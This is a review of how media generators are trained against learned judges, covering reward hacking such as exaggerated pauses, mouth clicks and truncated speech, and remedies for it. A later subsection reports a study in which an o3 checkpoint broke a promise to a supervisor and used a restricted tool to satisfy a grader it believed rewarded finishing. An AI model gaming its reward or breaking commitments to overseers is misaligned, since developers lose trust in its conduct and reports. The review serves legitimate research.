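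### Audio8-TTS, stage by stage

Cai and colleagues measured Audio8-TTS after each of its three training stages: supervised training, GRPO on WER and speaker similarity, and GRPO with the judge added.

| Measure | Supervised | WER and similarity | Judge added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, nine main languages (%) | 5.41 | 5.01 | 4.86 |
| Speaker similarity, nine main languages | 0.639 | 0.643 | 0.661 |
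| Error rate, thirteen other languages (%) | 22.36 | 22.53 | 20.77 |
| Speaker similarity, thirteen other languages | 0.638 | 0.637 | 0.679 |

In a blind test, listeners rated the first two models about equally and the third substantially higher. But on the main languages, the error rate fell more in the second stage than in the third. This mismatch is the best reason to think that the judge improved something the error rate does not measure.

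Cai and colleagues describe the listening test in only two sentences. They don't report Elo figures or the number of listeners or clips, so readers can't tell how large or how certain the improvement was.

The third model's result could also be due to extra training, because it started from the second model and was then trained further with a different reward. A fairer control would have continued the second stage for the same number of steps without the judge. That stage showed little improvement, which suggests that more of it would not have helped much, but this is a guess.

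The judge learned its standard from an earlier listening study by the same team. The paper does not describe the listeners in that study or in the final test. If they were the same people, the test shows that Audio8-TTS came closer to their taste, which is a weaker result than new listeners preferring it.

All the prompts in the last stage were in Chinese or English, yet it surprisingly lowered the error rate and raised the similarity in all thirteen other languages compared with the second stage. But error rate and similarity are the two qualities that a program can measure. A rhythm learned from Chinese and English could be wrong for Finnish even while the words and the voice improve, and only Finnish listeners could judge that.

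### Checking with a second judge

Listening tests are slow, so developers often evaluate speech with a scoring model that wasn't used in training. The speech model wasn't directly rewarded for exploiting that scorer's mistakes. Wang and colleagues evaluated FlowTTS-GRPO this way, with a second speaker network and a second predictor of audio quality. The table shows the gains on Chinese test sentences.

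| Measure | CosyVoice 3 | F5-TTS |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity, network used as reward | +0.029 | +0.031 |
| Similarity, second network | +0.027 | +0.017 |
| Quality, predictor used as reward | +0.18 | +0.20 |
| Quality, second predictor | +0.10 | +0.19 |

Every gain also appears on the second model, though some are noticeably smaller there. The two models use different scales, so the ratio of a gain on one to the same gain on the other is only a rough guide to how much of the improvement is real.

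The check also depends on how different the two models are. Both quality predictors here are versions of DNSMOS, so they may well make the same mistakes. Judges trained on the same ratings, or built from the same base model, have this problem too. The second judge must also be accurate. *Voxtral TTS* (2026), a report on another speech generator, describes UTMOS as only weakly correlated with human preference and poorly calibrated across languages, so its developers ran blind human comparisons.

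Wang and colleagues also had ten native speakers of Chinese and ten of English compare 30 samples from before and after training. The listeners preferred the trained versions of both generators, overall and for similarity to the reference voice. Because the reward combined similarity, recognition accuracy and predicted quality, the test can't show which of the three was responsible.

### When the judge is the only reward

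The *Fish Audio Drama 3 Technical Report* (2026) describes a speech generator trained, unusually, with a single reward and no KL penalty. The reward came from a model trained on human preferences between pairs of readings. The developers wanted the generator to follow stage directions such as "whisper". They left out rewards for correct transcripts and speaker similarity because, they argue, these penalise laughs, pauses and whispers.

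No recogniser contributed to the reward, so the error rate is a more independent check than usual. The table shows results on a standard test set. A reading "failed" if automatic checks rejected it, for example for silence or excessive length.

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Failed readings, Chinese (%) | 2.82 | 1.24 |
| Failed readings, English (%) | 3.40 | 1.84 |
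| CER, Chinese (%) | 1.66 | 1.00 |
| WER, English (%) | 3.49 | 2.20 |

Training on preferences alone did not make the model read the words less accurately. Most of the improvement in error rate came from avoiding outright failures. Once the developers regenerated the failed readings from both models, the error rates were almost equal, at 0.84 and 0.83 per cent in Chinese and 1.60 and 1.54 per cent in English.

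None of this measures whether people prefer the performance, and a separate experiment on the reward model gives some reason to ask them. The developers used recordings of four speakers reading the same sentences plainly and in several styles. They checked whether the reward model scored the styled recording above the plain one, with and without a written direction for that style. For whispering, adding the direction raised the share of pairs in which it did so from 10.6 to 62.2 per cent.

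It also made laughing and sad recordings, which had usually lost, win 64.4 and 54.3 per cent of their pairs. The effect was too weak to change the usual winner for the other three styles. With the matching direction, the happy recording scored higher in only 38.5 per cent of pairs, the confused one in 26.2 per cent and the clearly enunciated one in 8.1 per cent. A generator trained on these scores could learn to underplay those three styles even when users request them, and its error rate would not reveal the problem. However, some of the recordings may not have conveyed the style very strongly. A panel of listeners judging the same pairs could settle whether the fault lies in the scores or the recordings.

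### Public arenas

An arena uses listeners whom the developer did not choose, and it makes the size of a lead easy to check. *HeyGen Voice* (2026), a report on a voice-cloning system for videos, gives the standings in Artificial Analysis' arena for cloned voices on 9 October 2026. HeyGen Voice led with a score of 1201 ± 17, and a newer Qwen model scored 1182 ± 15. The two intervals overlap, and a 19-point lead corresponds to winning about 53 per cent of votes. Xiang and colleagues report a similarly narrow first place for Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS, based on 1,427 samples, with an interval that overlapped with that of a rival, Simba 3.2.

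Voters in the cloned-voice arena never hear the recording that the systems are copying, so a pleasant clone loses no votes for sounding unlike the speaker. HeyGen's developers acknowledge this and entered the version of their system that wins on delivery, not the one that best matches the speaker.

The larger problem with using arenas to evaluate a training method is that they rank finished products. The 84 models on Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard* differ in size, data and much else besides their rewards, so a high rank for a system trained with a judge does not show that the judge helped.

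Private tests modelled on arenas often have the same limitation. In the *StepAudio 3 Gen Technical Report* (2026), the developers prefer human comparisons to error rates, which they say capture little of what makes speech sound human. They collected 1,500 comparisons among six systems, and theirs came first. But each system spoke in a single voice, so listeners may have been choosing a voice they liked. A developer could test what reinforcement learning changed by having listeners compare the same model before and after that training, with both versions cloning the same speakers.

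### Long listening, other languages and variety

All these tests use short clips. A lively reading can win a ten-second comparison and still become tiring over an audiobook chapter, where the same rise in pitch returns in every paragraph. Researchers could test this by giving people a whole chapter in each voice and recording when they stop listening.

The tests also cover few languages. Wang and colleagues tested Chinese and English, and the eight voices in the cloned-voice arena are American and British. Cost does not rule out broader tests. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026) compares seven commercial and open systems in Indian languages. The leading system alone took part in 46,023 comparisons across ten languages, so its rating is known to within about three points. That study also compares finished systems, but the same method would work for two versions of one model.

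These listening tests also don't measure variety. Each trial presents one reading from each model, so a model that reads a sentence the same way every time could still win every trial. Listeners would need to hear several readings of a sentence from the same model to notice the repetition. Counting differences between sound codes, as Yang, Han and colleagues did, would be an easy first check, since their count agreed fairly well with what their raters heard.

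### Spending the money on people instead

A judge is built from human labels, so the natural alternative is to use such labels directly. Zhang and colleagues estimate the market value of their annotation at about 70,000 dollars, or roughly 28 cents per answer for 99,000 pairs with an average of 2.49 answers each.

Their run on human labels is a partial comparison, since it used the annotators' preferences without a judge. It gained 0.16 in naturalness, against 0.25 for online training with the judge, a difference that could be due to chance. The two runs also used different speech. The annotators had compared speech from other generators, while the online judge compared new readings by the model being trained, which people could also have done. The judge had already used the same human labels, so its run required more resources in total.

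A fair test would give two teams the same budget. One would buy labels for a judge and use it to train the generator. The other would pay people to compare the generator's own readings over several rounds, as Shin and colleagues did in Korean. New listeners would then compare the two results. At 28 cents an answer, the 600 choices in the Korean study would have cost about 170 dollars if one person judged each pair.

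Whether a learned judge costs less than human raters probably depends on how much feedback the training needs. *M5-TTS* scores 256 readings per batch, so a thousand batches would require 256,000 ratings. At SpeechJudge's price per rating, collecting them from people would cost about 73,000 dollars, slightly more than the whole SpeechJudge collection, and training would have to wait for the answers. For a few hundred comparisons, asking people is cheaper. A judge pays for itself when developers reuse it over several long runs, if it stays accurate on each new generator.

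## How do generators exploit a judge, and what limits it?

A judge that starts out accurate can become inaccurate within a single training run, because training the generator changes the speech the judge has to score. Developers fit the judge to ordinary recordings, natural or synthetic. Training then makes the generator more likely to produce whatever scores highest, and after enough updates it may produce readings unlike any that a rater has heard. If the judge overrates some of these, training reinforces them. The result is reward hacking, in which the score rises while the quality it is meant to measure stays the same or falls.

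### Too many pauses

*Imitation Learning for Elder-Facing Speech Synthesis* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case of a generator exploiting its judge. The team was training a Cantonese voice for older listeners. Healthcare professionals recorded 125 passages twice, once as they would speak to an older person and once in a neutral newsreading style. The team used 89 of these pairs to train a Bradley–Terry judge to score the elder-facing speech above the neutral speech. They fine-tuned a Cantonese version of CosyVoice 2 to imitate the professionals, then ran GRPO with the judge. Eight people aged 66 to 83 rated ten readings per system, from 1 (definitely dislike) to 5 (definitely like).

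| Speech | Silence (s) | Total length (s) | Syllable errors (%) | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals' recordings | 5.43 | 19.27 | 13.79 | 3.45 |
| Original generator | 3.39 | 14.52 | 14.89 | 2.53 |
| After imitation | 5.42 | 19.62 | 9.93 | 3.55 |
| GRPO, fixed judge | 11.51 | 27.62 | 11.58 | 2.70 |
| GRPO, judge retrained, stage 1 | 5.95 | 20.60 | 8.27 | 3.54 |
| GRPO, judge retrained, stage 2 | 5.36 | 19.62 | 7.54 | 3.78 |

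With a fixed judge, the generator learned to pause for more than twice as long as the professionals did, and the listeners' rating fell by 0.85. In one example, the judge gave two synthetic readings 3.50 and 3.67 but the professional's recording 2.67.

Han and colleagues conclude that the generator exaggerated the professionals' slow delivery. The judge's training data can explain this. If the better recording in a pair is usually the slower one, a judge can learn that slower is better. This judge would not have learned from the 89 pairs that speech can also be too slow, because no professional recorded a reading that was.

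### How far can training go?

The earlier estimate treats a fixed share of every rise in score as real improvement. That works only if the judge makes the same kinds of errors at very high scores as at ordinary ones. In that case, true quality would rise more slowly than the score but would never fall as the score rose.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that it does fall. Measuring this with people would have taken a huge number of ratings, so they let a large judge of text, with six billion parameters, stand in for people. They trained smaller judges on the large judge's preferences, optimised a language model against the smaller ones, and tracked the large judge's score as the measure of true quality. In reinforcement learning, the gain in true quality followed

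R(d) = d · (α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model, so it measures how far training has moved the model. The constant α describes how quickly quality rises at first, and β describes how quickly the judge's errors reduce the gain.

By this formula, quality peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level when d is e (about 2.7) times that value. With α at 1 and β at 0.5, for example, the gain peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7 and disappears when d reaches 7.4. The smaller judge's score keeps rising throughout. Training past the peak is called over-optimisation.

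Larger judges and more training data raised the peak. Judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Han and colleagues had only 89 pairs, although the threshold may well be different for speech.

DPO has no separate judge to exploit, but it has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same formula to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Longer answers often raise the score without improving the text, but quality still declined after correcting for length.

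The 2022 experiments did not produce a clean rule for how the safe distance depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model in which the quality of each possible output is an independent draw from a bell curve. They prove that

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true quality, K is the KL divergence that training may use, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible outputs that suit a given prompt.

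A generator allowed to move only K from its starting point can be about as selective as picking the best of e^K outputs, and the best of n draws from a bell curve lies about σ · √(2 log n) above the average. The data set the other limit, because M comparisons cover at most 2M outputs, and only a share p of those suit the prompt. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), moving further cannot add quality and may start to exploit the judge's errors.

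Because of the logarithm, extra data raises the limit only slightly. SpeechJudge-GRM was trained on about 42,000 pairs. If every output suited every prompt, doubling that number would raise the limit by only about 3 per cent.

The model leaves out generalisation, which makes real judges useful. Its outputs are independent, so comparing two of them gives no information about any other. Aouad and colleagues therefore tested the rule on text, using a 70-billion-parameter judge instead of people to supply the preferences. They trained smaller judges on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest judge, the square root of log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 57.1 per cent for M itself. Log M explained 99.0 per cent, so the experiment is stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula.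 The researchers selected among finished answers and did not train a generator.

### Clicks and missing endings

In the *RRPO* experiments, the generator exploited a judge that recognised emotions. Wang, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned CosyVoice 2 on 10,000 Mandarin recordings by one man, each labelled angry, happy, sad, surprised or fearful. In one run they then applied DiffRO, which passes the judge's gradients directly to the generator. The speech acquired mouth clicks and harsh plosives (the bursts of air in sounds such as "p" and "t"), which received high emotion scores. The *RRPO* run used the same method with a more robust judge. Twenty native speakers rated 50 sentences.

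| Training | Emotion | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 3.27 ± 0.09 | 3.65 ± 0.06 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.52 ± 0.06 | 3.72 ± 0.07 |
| DiffRO, ordinary judge | 3.65 ± 0.11 | 3.61 ± 0.13 |
| RRPO, sturdier judge | 3.78 ± 0.08 | 3.81 ± 0.09 |

Listeners rated speech higher for emotion but lower for naturalness after DiffRO than after supervised fine-tuning. Wang, Gao and colleagues call the loss of naturalness substantial, but it is only 0.11 points and the intervals overlap. The clicks are more direct evidence of hacking, though the paper does not count them or report how the judge scored readings with and without them.

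Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based TTS Models via Distribution Alignment Using GFlowNets*, saw a different failure, in which readings suddenly stopped early. Their method, GOAT, has no learned judge. The team had noticed that CosyVoice 2 makes more mistakes when it is unsure which code to choose next (a correlation of about 0.64 on 200 difficult sentences). They therefore rewarded readings that the original model considered probable:

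reward = (probability of the whole reading)^(1/T)

Training is meant to make each reading's probability proportional to its reward. The temperature T ends below 1, which favours the most probable readings more strongly than the original model does.

The paper doesn't explain why this cuts speech short, but the reason may be that a reading's probability is a product with one factor for each code, so every extra code makes it smaller. Suppose each code has a probability of 0.3, and stopping mid-sentence has a probability of one in a million. Dropping the last second of speech removes 25 codes, whose combined probability is about one in ten trillion. The shortened reading is then roughly ten million times as probable as the complete one. The original model still rarely stops early, because there are so many possible complete readings that their total probability is much higher. Lowering T shifts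 probability towards readings that are individually more probable, including the shortened ones.

### Remedies for a known fault

If developers can predict how a generator will exploit a judge, they can penalise that behaviour directly, as Cai and colleagues did for Audio8-TTS. Their critic marks readings down for short pauses, so a generator could raise its score by pausing longer, much as the Cantonese voice did.

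Their penalty compares each reading's length with that of the human recording. With ρ as the ratio of the two,

cost = log(ρ / 1.35), with a minimum of 0 and a fixed maximum

If the human apology lasts two seconds, a reading can last up to 2.7 seconds without a penalty. A three-second reading gets a penalty of 0.11, and a four-second one gets 0.39. The team scales the penalty within each group like the other scores, with a minimum divisor of 0.1, then multiplies it by a weight λ and subtracts the result from the reading's advantage.

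Training raises the weight λ when more than 15 per cent of readings exceed the free limit and lowers it when fewer do. This technique, called dual ascent, lets developers choose how often an overlong reading is acceptable instead of guessing the weight that would achieve it.

On a fixed set of test sentences, the average length of the generated readings stayed within 6 per cent of its starting value, and fewer than 5 per cent of them were more than 50 per cent longer than the human recording. The critic's scores still improved, so the generator did not need much extra length to raise them. But Cai and colleagues do not report a run without the penalty, so it is unclear how long the speech would otherwise have become.

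The penalty has no effect if all the readings in a group are equally overlong, because it only compares them with each other. It measures only total length, so a generator could lengthen its pauses and rush the words between them. It also doesn't address other artefacts, such as buzzing, which Cai and colleagues did not evaluate.

Another approach is to add a second reward that falls when the generator exploits the judge. This worked in the role-play experiment by Ren and colleagues, where the style score encouraged repetitive sounds. A speech recogniser transcribes these sounds as extra characters, so a reward for accurate words penalised them.

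Han and colleagues tried the same thing without success. Their GRPO run with a fixed judge already included a pronunciation reward, based on a speech recogniser and combined with the judge's score by a harmonic mean. Silence adds no wrong syllables, so the generator could more than double its pauses with little effect on this reward. A second reward protects only against faults it can detect. A reward that measured the share of silence would probably have worked, but someone would first have had to realise that silence was the problem.

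### Remedies that do not need a diagnosis

The KL penalty discourages every departure from the starting model. In the Japanese experiment, it stopped the kana reward from lengthening the generator's output, but in the Cantonese one, a penalty with a weight of 0.1 throughout did not prevent the pauses. This may be because lengthening a pause adds little to the penalty. Once a pause has begun, another silent code is already quite likely, so extending the pause requires only small changes in probability.

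When Gao, Schulman and Hilton varied the weight of the KL penalty, true quality depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, so the penalty acted like stopping training earlier. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. If it holds for speech, a KL penalty helps by stopping the generator near its peak in true quality, and developers need listeners or a second judge to find that peak.

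Slower optimisation works in a similar way. In GOAT, Liu, Fang and colleagues start T at 1, where the reward matches the original model, and gradually lower it to 0.825. They also raise the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, over the first 20 steps and then reduce it smoothly. The aim is to prevent large early updates from locking in a shortcut. The table shows the English results when they changed one setting at a time. Each error rate is the best of three checkpoints. When hacking occurred, the team used checkpoints from before it took hold.

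| Change | Early hacking reported | Best WER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen settings | No | 2.16 |
| Constant learning rate | Yes | 2.64 |
| Maximum learning rate five times higher | Yes | 2.78 |
| Maximum learning rate halved | No | 2.79 |
| T at 0.825 from the start | No | 2.71 |
| T lowered to 0.725 | Yes | 2.14 |
| T lowered only to 0.925 | No | 3.05 |

The learning rate clearly matters. Gradually lowering T seems to matter less for hacking, because training looked, if anything, more stable without it. The error rate was higher without it, though. Each row appears to come from a single run, and the team used no human listeners.

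None of these changes removes the generator's incentive to end its output early. They let it collect the useful part of the reward before it learns the shortcut, so the right settings depend on how long training lasts. To choose those settings, developers need to recognise the fault in trial runs, though they don't need to predict it. Recognising it was easy here because the output suddenly became shorter, but a gradual loss of expression would be much harder to spot.

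*RRPO* changes the judge instead, making it harder for small changes in the sound to produce large changes in the score. The team fine-tuned it in three ways:

- **Label smoothing** replaces certain labels with slightly uncertain ones. A recording labelled angry becomes 92 per cent angry and 2 per cent each of the other four emotions, which discourages extreme scores.
- **Energy-adaptive mixup** adds a piece of one recording to another and mixes their labels according to how long and loud the added piece is. A brief, quiet sound should then shift the judge's answer only a little.
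- **Adversarial training** calculates which small change to the judge's internal representation of a recording would increase its error most, then trains the judge to give the right answer despite that change.

Listeners rated naturalness 0.20 points higher with this judge than with the ordinary one, which is more than chance would usually produce. Compared with supervised fine-tuning, the gain in emotion was clear, at 0.26 points, but the 0.09-point gain in naturalness could be due to chance.

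Wang, Gao and colleagues also tested the judges on three collections of emotional speech by other people. Accuracy rose from 66.0 to 68.0 per cent on the English collection, and from 50.9 to 54.8 per cent and 64.4 to 81.7 per cent on the two Chinese ones. Most of the gain came from label smoothing and mixup; adversarial training improved accuracy on one collection and slightly reduced it on the others. The researchers argue that a judge that works well on varied speech is harder to exploit. That is plausible, but all of these recordings were made by people, and a generator can produce sounds that no person would. A more direct test would be to add clicks to neutral recordings and measure how much each judge's scores change.

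The paper also doesn't make clear whether the ordinary judge was trained on the same 10,000 labelled recordings. If it wasn't, some of the improvement may come from the extra labels rather than the three techniques.

### Retraining the judge

Every remedy so far leaves the judge fixed during the run. The alternative is to keep retraining it on the generator's latest output. Han and colleagues ran GRPO, collected the generator's readings, and discarded those with many syllable errors or extreme scores from the judge. They then retrained the judge to rank the remaining readings below the professionals' recordings and above the neutral ones. They repeated this process five times. If the generator starts to pause too much, the next version of the judge is trained to rank those readings below the professionals'.

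This stage eliminated the excessive pauses, but the listeners' rating only returned to about that of imitation (3.54 against 3.55). The second stage added 5,000 sentences that no professional had recorded. The team sorted the generator's readings of these sentences into groups with similar error rates, ranked each group by the judge's own scores, and retrained the judge on the rankings. The rating rose to 3.78, a statistically significant improvement over imitation, but the size of the gain is uncertain because there were only eight listeners.

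The second stage takes its rankings from the judge's own scores, so it gives the judge no new information about what people like. It may help by exposing the judge and the generator to more varied text. The first stage does use a human standard, but it always ranks the professionals' recordings first, even if listeners would prefer some of the synthetic readings. In the final test, listeners rated those recordings lower than three of the synthetic voices.

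New human labels would avoid both problems. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this on text, again with a large judge in place of people. In each of four rounds, the current language model answered 1,000 prompts twice, and the large judge picked the better answer in each pair. The researchers then trained a new small judge and optimised the language model against it.

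In the first round, quality collapsed once the model had moved far enough from its starting point. By the fourth, quality stayed above zero even at large distances, and the gap between the small judge's scores and true quality had narrowed. Pooling the labels from all four rounds worked best. Part of that advantage comes from having more data, but fresh labels help even when they replace old ones, since using only the newest labels also prevented the collapse while giving each judge no more data than in the first round.

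Restarting each round from the original supervised model was the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's model, it often failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation, and its outputs had become less varied. Averaging scores from different rounds' judges was no better than using the newest judge when the judges were small, but averaging worked better with larger judges. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained in every version.

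None of Audio8-TTS, *RRPO* and the Cantonese system collected new human ratings for its judge during reinforcement learning. Cost is probably not the main obstacle, since 1,000 new pairs per round would cost about 700 dollars at SpeechJudge's annotation price. Raters don't need to know about a fault in advance, but they do have to notice it. Raters who hear short clips would quickly notice five extra seconds of silence but miss a melody that becomes tiresome only after a chapter.

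### Models that reason about their grader

A speech generator can exploit a judge without reasoning about it, because training reinforces whatever scores well, even a click. Language models can also reason about what a grader (whatever scores their output) is likely to reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI studied this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run, without safety training.

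A model that follows its developers' wishes behaves the same as one that follows the grader, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers therefore made two copies of each version and trained them on different sets of invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. If a model mainly follows the grader, its two copies should behave very differently.

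In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it couldn't finish its coding task without the tool. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when its documents described a grader that rewards finishing, and 9 per cent when they described one that rewards honesty. An early version broke it 40 and 24 per cent of the time, respectively.

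The team also used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, the models sided with the grader over users or developers more often as the run went on, though the increase varied by test. Their choices between users, developers and a fictional EU regulation changed comparatively little.

The study concerns text models and does not show that speech generators behave this way. The team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), distinguishes reward-seeking, in which a model acts on its beliefs about the grader, from reward hacking, which can also come from a narrow habit. Such a habit is enough to explain the extra pauses and clicks, and training with a better judge can remove it. Reward-seeking may be harder to remove, because a model that correctly works out what an accurate judge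 rewards will score just as well as one that shares its developers' aims.

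## Do the same methods work for images, music and creative writing?

The training loop carries over to images, music and creative writing with few changes, and the judges fail in similar ways. These media differ a lot in how much of the output a program can check.

### Images

*Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses one kind of judge for faithfulness, meaning how exactly a picture follows the request, and another for aesthetics, because a picture can be beautiful and still show the wrong thing.

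To score faithfulness, a language model turns each request into yes/no questions, 18.5 on average, such as whether there is a dog and whether the dog is brown. A judge model that can read images answers them, and the reward is the share of yes answers. If there is no dog, every question about the dog's colour or position counts as a no, because the judge might otherwise say yes to "is the dog brown?" after seeing a brown sofa. On 1,810 questions about 100 images, the judge's answers matched a human annotator's 91.9 per cent of the time. For aesthetics, the team used PickScore, a Bradley–Terry judge trained on about 500,000 human choices between images.

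They trained FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator, with the method from *Flow-GRPO*. Training on PickScore alone lowered faithfulness by 1.1 per cent. Training on the checklist alone raised faithfulness by 6.8 per cent but lowered PickScore by 2.5 per cent. Training on both rewards, each scaled separately as in GDPO, raised PickScore by 3.5 per cent and faithfulness by 10.5 per cent, which was, oddly, more than the checklist alone had achieved. The conflict was sharper in another generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Training it on a stronger preference judge, HPSv3, raised that judge's score by 33 per cent but cut faithfulness by about 14 per cent.

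Having both rewards seems to matter more than how developers combine them. In a direct comparison on 1,000 requests, with Gemini as the judge, separate scaling beat a plain weighted sum of the same two rewards only 51.3 per cent of the time.

People also compared the Stable Diffusion model trained on both rewards with six alternatives, and it won 64.1 per cent of 1,899 votes. This average includes a 95.5 per cent win over a model trained on ImageReward, a preference judge that evidently made its generator much worse. The model trained on both rewards won 55.9 per cent of votes against the starting model and 56.2 per cent against the model trained on PickScore alone, so the improvement people saw was modest.

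Adding more preference judges didn't help. A model trained on four judges together lost 70.2 per cent of votes against the model trained on PickScore and the checklist. Ban and colleagues suggest that the four share a bias towards attractive pictures, so combining them strengthens the bias. Replacing PickScore with a checklist of aesthetic questions gave a result 1.7 points worse, which could be chance, and needed about ten times as much computing.

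### Video with sound

When a video has sound, a judge also has to assess whether the two fit together. For *VA-Judger*, Huang, Tu and colleagues (2026) collected about 10,300 comparisons in which annotators chose the better of two clips and marked the qualities that decided their choice. Their generative judge scores both clips on five qualities before choosing one. In its last stage of training, half the reward is for making the right choice and half is for ranking the clips correctly on the qualities the annotators marked.

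VA-Judger agreed with people on 68.4 per cent of 1,150 test pairs. Seven automatic measures of picture, sound or the match between them matched people's choices 50.4 to 57.0 per cent of the time, and the best combination of them did so 58.7 per cent of the time. On close pairs, in which one generator had produced both clips from the same prompt, VA-Judger agreed with people 66.0 per cent of the time.

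The team then used it to train LTX-2, an open video generator, and 20 adults chose among three versions for each of 200 prompts. The version trained with VA-Judger received 62.3 per cent of the 4,000 choices. OmniNFT, a version trained on separate automatic measures, received 27.6 per cent, and the starting model received 10.1 per cent. The test doesn't show how much the human comparisons contributed to this lead, because viewers did not see another version that the team had trained using Qwen3-Omni, the model underlying VA-Judger, without any of those comparisons.

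One measure, DeSync, got worse with VA-Judger, rising from 0.430 to 0.592. It estimates how far sound and picture are out of step, so lower is better. It fell to 0.335 with the plain Qwen3-Omni judge and to 0.226 with OmniNFT, whose reward included it. Huang and colleagues regard OmniNFT's low figure as a likely sign of reward hacking, but that doesn't explain why their own model got worse on this measure.

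Perhaps the annotators rarely chose by timing, so the judge learned to ignore it. The measure of timing may also be poor. On the close pairs, people preferred the clip that a synchronisation network rated better only 46.8 per cent of the time. Asking viewers whether each sound comes at the right moment would help to settle this.

### Sound effects and music

StepAudio 3 Gen also produces singing, sound effects and music, and its developers found a way to score all of them through text. As the *StepAudio 3 Gen Technical Report* explains, an audio model writes a caption for each output, and a language model scores how well the caption matches the request, from 0 to 100. It does this four times, and the reward uses the average:

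reward = (average match / 100) · e^(−3 · error rate)

The second factor applies only when the request includes words to speak, and an error rate above 50 per cent makes the whole reward zero. One wrong word in the eight-word apology would reduce a reading's reward by 31 per cent. The developers also discard any group whose rewards have a standard deviation below 0.02, so that GRPO doesn't magnify trivial differences.

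Comparing a user's request with a caption of the output is easier than judging the sound directly, but the reward can only reflect what the caption mentions. If a user asks for slow piano over rain, two outputs captioned "slow piano with rain" would score about the same, even if one had a lovely melody and the other a dull one.

The developers also removed ambiguous and hard-to-verify requests. This makes the reward less noisy, but it probably removes many requests about mood, which matter a lot in music. Their listening tests cover only speech and the design of new voices, so there is no evidence on whether this training improved the music.

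A judge of quality could capture some of what captions miss. Lin, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Cottage*, built one for sound generated from text. It rates how well a clip matches its request and, separately, how good the clip sounds. The team paid for five quality ratings of each of 10,362 clips.

The judge first learned to imitate written explanations of the human ratings, as GSRM did. The team then used reinforcement learning with a reward that takes the judge's uncertainty into account. The judge analyses each clip eight times, and the spread of the eight scores shows how unsure it is. The probability that clip A is better than clip B is

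p = Φ((a − b) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Here a is the score from one analysis of A, b is the average score of B, σ_A and σ_B are the spreads of their scores, and Φ uses the bell curve to turn the result into a probability p. For each comparison, the analysis receives a reward of √p if people preferred A and √(1 − p) if they preferred B.

Suppose a is 3.4 and b is 3.0. If both spreads are 0.2, p is 92 per cent, and the reward for the analysis is 0.96 if people preferred A and 0.28 if they preferred B. If both spreads are 0.8, p is only 64 per cent, and the reward is 0.80 if they preferred A and 0.60 if they preferred B. Greater uncertainty therefore lowers the reward for a correct prediction and raises it for a wrong one.

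Reinforcement learning raised the correlation between the ratings of Lin and colleagues' judge and listeners' quality ratings from 0.53 to 0.61 on one test set and from 0.48 to 0.56 on another. In GSRM, reinforcement learning failed after imitation training on only 500 examples. Both judges started from Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, but Lin and colleagues completed the imitation training first and rewarded comparisons instead of exact ratings. Either difference could explain their better result.

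Lin and colleagues did not train a generator with their judge, and they warn that a generator trained this way could overfit to the judge's scores. A developer who does train one might be able to use the spread to skip groups of clips whose scores differ by less than the judge's uncertainty.

### Splitting a story into questions

Fiction has almost no correct answers to grade against. A program can check a story's length, but not whether its ending is moving. A rubric helps by splitting one vague judgement into many specific ones, much as the image checklist does.

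In the method that Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe, a language model writes 7 to 20 criteria for each request and marks how important each one is. A second model checks them one by one, and the reward is

reward = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

If a user asks for a story about a lighthouse keeper who receives someone else's letter, the rubric might require that the letter is meant for someone else (weight 1.0), that the keeper decides what to do with it (0.7), that the sea can be heard (0.3) and that the story doesn't explain its own moral (0.9). A story that meets every requirement but the last would score 2.0 / 2.9, or 0.69.

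Gunjal and colleagues tested rubrics on medicine and science, not fiction. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that doctors wrote criteria for, a model trained with rubrics scored 35.9 per cent, compared with 23.9 per cent for one trained on a single rating from 1 to 10. The best results came from showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall score, which also avoids choosing exact weights.

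The rubrics worked less well, at 32.0 per cent, when the model that wrote them had not seen a good answer to the question. This could be a problem for fiction, where there is no single good answer to base the criteria on.

A rubric also covers only what its author thought of. The lighthouse story could meet all four criteria and still be lifeless. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that when a rubric provides the reward, quality on unfamiliar tests rises and then falls during training, as it does with learned judges. In *RISE-RL* (2026), ordinary rubric training made a small model's creative writing less coherent and worse in style.

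In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) studied this on short stories written by Qwen3-4B. When they trained the model on one criterion at a time, the stories kept improving on that criterion for 200 steps, but their overall quality peaked at about step 100. They therefore started with one criterion and added another every 100 steps, giving the newest criterion half of the total weight.

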